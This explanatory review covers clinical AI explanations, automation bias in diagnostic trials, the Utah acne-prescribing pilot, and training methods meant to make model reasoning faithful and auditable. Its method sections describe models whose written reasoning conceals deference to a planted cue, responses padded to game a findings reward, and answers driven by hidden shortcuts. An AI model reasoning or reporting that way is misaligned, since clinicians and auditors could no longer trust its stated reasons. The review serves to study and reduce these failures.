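If explanations protect patients, doctors should catch more of a model's errors when they see its reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using heat maps as the explanations. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing trouble, including chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favored pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

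| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, which was a clue to the shortcut, but most clinicians did not use it. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased in this way. An explanation can therefore show signs of a problem and still not help readers who don't know what to look for.

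Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly worse than when they decided alone. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) gave 220 physicians advice about chest X-rays, along with either the suspicious area marked on the image or similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were more accurate (92.8% against 85.3%). When it was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time with either kind of explanation.

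A marked area makes good advice more convincing, and apparently bad advice too. These studies used hypothetical patients, so the doctors had less reason to be careful than in a clinic. They also couldn't examine the patient or order another test, as they normally would to settle a doubt.

None of the three studies tested long written reasoning. Qazi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received only correct advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Written advice and training did not protect them from the errors. But every doctor saw the model's text, so the trial can't show whether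 a bare diagnosis would have misled them more or less.

Clinicians seem to want practical guidance more than an explanation of how the model works. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. The clinicians' needs varied with their role and the situation. They also reported limited legal and organizational support for dealing with errors or uncertain outputs.

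Sixteen people in one country can't represent a profession, but their answers fit ONC's remark that clinicians rarely opened the model descriptions. They also suggest that a record for auditors and an explanation for doctors should be different documents. Doctors need a few findings they can quickly check against the patient, while auditors have more time and need the inputs, versions and outputs to rerun the case.

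### Five hundred acne patients in Utah

A pilot in Utah tries to establish safety without relying on the AI's reasons. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review that month, describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

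How much could this review find? If a certain error affects a share $p$ of patients, the chance that it occurs at least once among $n$ of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An error that affects 1% of patients has a 63% chance of appearing in the first 100 patients and a 99% chance of appearing in the first 500. For an error that affects 1 in 1,000, the chances are 10% and 39%. If 500 reviews found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

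These figures hold only if the physician recognizes every error, and the trials above give reason to doubt that. A reviewer who sees the AI's choice before forming an opinion may approve it too readily. A harder test would be to hide the choice in some cases and compare it with what the physician would have prescribed. Even then, agreement between the physician and the AI doesn't show whether the acne cleared up or the treatment irritated the skin. Finding that out requires following the patients.

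The weekly sample matters as much as the first 500 reviews, because a shortcut that works for the first patients may fail for later ones or after an update to the model. A random sample will contain few patients from any small group, so reviewers would do better to draw extra cases from patients who differ from the early ones.

Acne suits this kind of audit because it is common, the allowed treatments are few, most mistakes are correctable, and the results are visible within months. A hospital could reasonably accept an acne system that doesn't explain its choices, provided that follow-up is good. It could not build the same record for a rare disease, where 500 similar patients might take decades to arrive, or for a child struggling to breathe, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. In those cases someone has to check each recommendation. The most useful thing a model can supply is a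 specific claim that a clinician can check against the patient, such as a narrowing at a stated place on the X-ray. The clinician can check that claim whether or not it led the model to its answer.

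## Can training or design make the reasoning checkable?

Researchers have tried to make a model's reasoning more trustworthy by rewarding correct steps, rewarding explanations that predict the model's behavior, and changing how fine-tuning treats its examples. Others have used explicit rules instead of the language model to make the decision.

### Rewarding steps that match a radiologist's report

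Radiologists already write down much of their reasoning. A report lists findings, such as a hazy area in the right lung, and then gives an impression, such as a partly collapsed lung. *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used such reports for process supervision, much as *MedCaseReasoning* used case reports for fine-tuning.

The researchers gave GPT-4o a question about an X-ray, the correct answer and the report. GPT-4o planned which findings to check, looked them up in the report and combined the results into an argument. If the report didn't mention a finding, GPT-4o treated it as normal. The researchers kept only arguments in which every finding matched the report. This left reasoning for 59,000 of the 1.2 million training questions with answers.

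They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on both kinds of example with SFT, then used GRPO, the algorithm behind MedVLM-R1. A response earned 1 point for the right layout and 1 for the correct answer. On questions with a report, it also earned the share of its stated findings that agreed with the report:

$$R_f=\frac{\text{stated findings that match the report}}{\text{all stated findings}}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers "pneumonia" and lists a cloudy area in the left lower lung, an enlarged heart and a broken rib. The report describes the cloudy area, says the heart is not enlarged and doesn't mention the ribs. Only one of the three findings matches the report, so the total reward is 2.33. If the model had listed only the cloudy area, the reward would be 3.

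Padding a response could raise this score, as it could the Knowledge Index. A statement that something is normal counts as correct if the report doesn't mention it, so adding three such statements would raise the share of correct statements to four in six and the reward to 2.67 without fixing either error. GRPO also still gives every statement in a response the same advantage, whether true or false.

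Fan and colleagues scored the reasoning by averaging three measures: how many of the findings were true, how many of the expected findings the model included, and how many of its findings were relevant. The score rose from 0.349 for the original model to 0.531, compared with 0.472 for GPT-4o. But the model still left out many expected findings, averaging between 0.24 and 0.52 on that measure, depending on the type of question.

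The reward for correct findings contributed little to this. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.512 without it and 0.525 with it. Fan and colleagues call process supervision essential, which is too strong for a gain of that size. Extra data may also explain some of the gain, because the version with the reward was also trained on the questions with reports during reinforcement learning, while the other version was trained on just the answer-only questions.

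Adding answer-only examples to the SFT stage improved both accuracy and the reasoning score, compared with SFT on the reasoning examples alone. Training on answers therefore need not damage written reasoning if the training data also include some reasoning.

#### A correct step that doesn't lead to the answer

One of the paper's own examples shows what the reward can't check. The argument GPT-4o built from a report describes a normal-sized heart, no widening of the space between the lungs, no sign of cloudy lungs or fluid, and a correctly placed catheter. But it concludes that the answer is the option listing an enlarged heart, a widened space between the lungs, cloudy lungs, fluid and a support device.

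A response could earn the full 3 points even if its argument contradicts its answer, because the reward separately checks whether the findings match the report and whether the answer matches the answer key.

Even when a model's argument is consistent, its answer could have come from a cue such as the scanner mark. CheXagent-3B, an earlier X-ray model, was about as accurate as ChestX-Reasoner on the disease questions even though its reasoning scores were near zero, so a model can evidently answer these questions without such steps. To check whether a stated finding affects the answer, researchers would have to edit the model's reasoning, as Bhowal and colleagues did with LLaVA-Med.

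### Rewarding explanations that predict the model's behavior

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards the connection between reasoning and answer more directly. A model answers the same question with and without a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one option. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the cued question and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts the first model's answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

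Take the teenager with rigid muscles and a fever after surgery, and suppose the only options are dantrolene, which is correct, and cyproheptadine. Without a cue, the model chooses dantrolene. When the question adds that a professor favors cyproheptadine, it switches. Its reasoning might take either of these forms (the wording is invented):

| Reasoning with the cue | Simulator's prediction without the cue | Model's real answer without the cue | Counts as faithful? |
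|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline can cause serotonin syndrome, so give cyproheptadine | Cyproheptadine | Dantrolene | No |
| The exhaled carbon dioxide suggests dantrolene, but I will defer to the professor and choose cyproheptadine | Dantrolene | Dantrolene | Yes |

When the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to admit the influence, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then makes the successful version, $r^+$, more probable and the failed one, $r^-$, less probable. Leaving out a small constant, the loss is

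$$-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

The weight $R$ is larger when the reasoning changes whether the simulator's prediction is right. Claiming an influence that didn't exist also misleads the simulator, so the model can't succeed by attributing every answer to the professor.

The patient still gets the wrong drug in both rows. The method trains the model to report its deference but doesn't train it to defer less.

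#### Large gains on cues, small ones elsewhere

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of error in one score, the *G-mean*:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

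Training a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general-knowledge questions with cues raised its G-mean on MedQA from 0.247 to 0.718, although it had not trained on MedQA. If there were no false alarms, an auditor would catch 52% of the answers influenced by cues, up from 6%, but would still miss almost half.

The gains were much smaller for cues *against* an option. With Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model fitted its training examples of cues against an option perfectly but did little better on new questions. This is a serious gap because such cues are common in hospital notes, for example that a colleague has already ruled out malignant hyperthermia, and they are sometimes wrong.

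Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning.

Another experiment suggests why. The researchers put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss when it explained in advance how it would react. A model that reads X-rays would face a similar problem. Nobody tells it which of the image's many features an auditor will later change, so reporting the influence of a scanner mark is much harder than reporting the influence of a professor's opinion.

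The method needs no expert labels, but it usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. A two-hour run that used rewriting reached a G-mean that reinforcement learning alone took more than ten hours to reach.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, identify the earlier steps that logically support each later one, then measure how much the model also relies on the rest of the text. Fine-tuning based on this idea improved faithfulness on math and multi-step questions without lowering accuracy. They also found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so faithfulness needs to be tested separately from accuracy.

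### Giving less weight to shortcut examples

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), a modified form of SFT that checks the gradient of each training example for two warning signs.

One is disagreement with a validation set, a separate collection of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work. $A$ is the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the validation set's gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. The other sign is a gradient that comes mostly from the answer. $R$ is the answer tokens' share of the total gradient size, summed over all the answer and reasoning tokens. With the researchers' settings, an example's shortcut score and its weight in training are

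$$S=\max(0,\,0.3-A)+\max(0,\,R-0.5),\qquad w=e^{-3S}$$

An example with $A=0.4$ and $R=0.4$ has a score of 0 and keeps its full weight. One with $A=-0.1$ and $R=0.8$ scores 0.7, so its weight falls to 0.12.

SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It halves the part that comes from the answer tokens if $R$ is too high, and removes the part that lies along the validation gradient if $A$ is below 0.3. The second edit makes sense when $A$ is negative, because it stops the example from pushing against the validation gradient. But when $A$ is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that would have helped.

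#### Results on three artificial tasks

Cao and colleagues tested SART on a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, about two thousand times smaller than the model behind ChestX-Reasoner. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5, which gives the wrong answer for 6 + 1. The other two tasks used made-up financial and causal rules.

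| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Best alternative (removing harmful examples) | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART, weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| SART, gradient edits only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| SART, both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

These are large gains, but the paper's search over settings lists only 87.6% and 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings as in the last row.

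The tasks may also differ from the medical problem in whether the training labels are correct. The shortcut rule governed 70% of the training examples. If that means it set their labels, many labels were wrong, and 6 + 1, for example, would be labeled as at least 10. In the invented hospital, all the diagnoses are correct and the scanner mark merely accompanies them. SART also had 500 validation examples that followed the true rule, a quarter as many as the training set. Training directly on those 500 would be an obvious comparison, but it isn't among the eleven alternatives the researchers tested.

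In answer-only fine-tuning, the target has no reasoning tokens, so the answer's share of the gradient is always 100%. The second warning sign therefore penalizes every example equally, leaving only the validation set to distinguish shortcut examples from good ones.

That could still be useful, because the remedy that Müller and Berens tested required someone to know about the irrelevant attribute. With SART, a hospital would need only labeled scans from a place where the mark is uninformative, even if nobody had noticed the mark. An auditor could then check the examples with the lowest weights for clues to the shortcut. But SART doesn't make the model's written reasoning any more faithful, and it leaves no record of how the model reached a particular patient's diagnosis.

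### Letting explicit rules decide

The remaining approach is much older than language models. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, reasoned with rules written by experts. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) notes that many such systems relied on knowledge that people entered by hand, which made them hard to expand.

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes a modern version for infections such as dengue. An existing program scores each disease using a knowledge graph, a network of links between diseases and findings. Das's engine takes those scores as given and applies explicit rules to the patient's data. For each step, it records the facts used, the rule's name, the conclusion and the reason.

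One patient had concentrated blood and slightly low platelets, which both supported dengue. The recorded white cell count added nothing to the dengue score, and nobody had tested for the virus itself. One rule recommends a test if an important finding is missing and the test is on an approved list, so it can recommend a dengue test here. An auditor can trace that recommendation to the missing result and the entry on the list.

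All 33,867 traces contained the required fields. In 99.29% of checks, the engine's records of what had been measured and how fully it was represented were consistent, and the disagreements fell into five repeated patterns. Das also deliberately damaged some traces, for example by inserting a false fact about the patient or the name of a nonexistent rule. The checking program caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 undamaged traces.

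An auditor can use such a record to find which rule changed a recommendation. In another test, Das made the engine treat some partly encoded findings as missing, which changed the recommended actions in 20 of 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, advice to rest and drink fluids replaced a recommendation for urgent review. Replaying the rules reproduced every change and showed which rule had caused it. An auditor can't check a chain of thought this way, because nobody can rerun the text to get the answer.

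Das states that these figures concern the structure of the record and that "traceability enables rule inspection, not clinical validation". If a rule contained the wrong threshold, the engine would repeat the mistake for every patient and still produce a complete trace each time. Clinicians reviewed only the recommendations policy, and the study did not measure whether patients or doctors benefited.

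The design lets a language model put conclusions into ordinary prose, but only those the rules have already produced. Das has not tested this part, and the reports in the study came from fixed templates. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), which describes the program that scores the diseases, also leaves this step for later. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials that does include it. A logic solver decides whether the patient qualifies, and a language model then explains the solver's output.

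#### The weak point is getting the facts in

Most patient information isn't structured data, so many rule-based systems use a language model to extract the facts. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both the extraction and the rules on lung cancer guidelines. Given the same facts, rules matched the treatment scenario in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The best language model setup matched it in 59.5%, and asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%.

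But the rules depended heavily on their inputs. In a related test, a small language model extracted the facts from the records. Agreement was 67.0% when the model filled in a fixed set of fields, but fell to 24.7% when it supplied a free-text summary and its own estimate of the cancer's stage. Lu and colleagues used only small models, and stronger ones would probably extract facts more accurately and follow the guidelines better.

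They also reduced the work of writing rules by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the code, which the researchers then tested and reviewed.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a system in daily use. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical messages a month from Indian families. A language model identifies which of 184 listed symptoms a message mentions, along with details such as the stage of pregnancy. Then 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether the message describes an emergency.

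On 427 test messages, the system caught 81.0% of emergencies, compared with 56.5% for an earlier version in which the language model decided using a list of danger signs. Most of that gain came from writing the rules down. When the language model made the decision itself using the same rules, it caught 83.7%, and the difference from 81.0% could easily be chance. Moving the decision out of the model therefore made mistakes traceable without a measurable loss of accuracy, though it cost about 1.5 times as much per message.

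The system still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies in the test, but its developers can find out why it makes a mistake. In one case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, so clinicians could fix the error by widening the rule. In another, someone asked about swelling in an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that the mother had trouble breathing. Anyone could spot this extraction error by comparing the recorded symptom with the message.

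Jagga and colleagues had enough labeled messages to try fine-tuning a model but chose not to. Fine-tuning would have put the clinical policy into weights that the medical team couldn't read or edit, and every change would have required retraining. They kept the rules outside the model instead, and clinicians added 48 new ones after deployment.

Extraction errors are easier to catch if each fact comes with its source. In *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), every extracted statement includes the exact words that support it. The system can also label a statement as contradicted, both supported and contradicted, or unknown, so it doesn't treat missing information as a "no".

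### Comparing the four

| Approach | Expert work needed | Accuracy | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct steps (ChestX-Reasoner) | Little new work where reports already exist | Higher after the full training, but the step reward's share is unclear | Whether the stated findings match the image |
| Rewarding faithfulness (Counterfactual Simulation Training) | None | Usually 1 to 2 points lower | Whether the reasoning reveals the influence of cues like those in training |
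| Reweighting SFT examples (SART) | A labeled validation set without the shortcut | Much higher, on small artificial tasks | Which training examples looked like shortcuts |
| Explicit rules (Das's engine and similar systems) | Writing, reviewing and updating the rules | Depends on the rules and the extracted facts | Each rule-based step from the recorded facts to the recommendation |

Explicit rules make the reasoning easiest to audit, because the recorded steps are the ones that produced the recommendation. They suit tasks where doctors already follow a written guideline, such as choosing a cancer treatment or deciding whether a symptom is urgent. They help less with reading an X-ray, where the hard part is recognizing the finding. Das's engine also doesn't handle images yet.

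A hospital could use a model trained to describe findings, then apply rules to those findings to reach a diagnosis. If the rules received only the stated findings, a scanner mark could affect the diagnosis only by changing one of them. The model might report a shadow because of the mark, but a radiologist could see from the image that there was no shadow. None of these studies tested this combination on scans, and its accuracy would depend on how many findings the model missed. ChestX-Reasoner left out about half or more of the expected findings.
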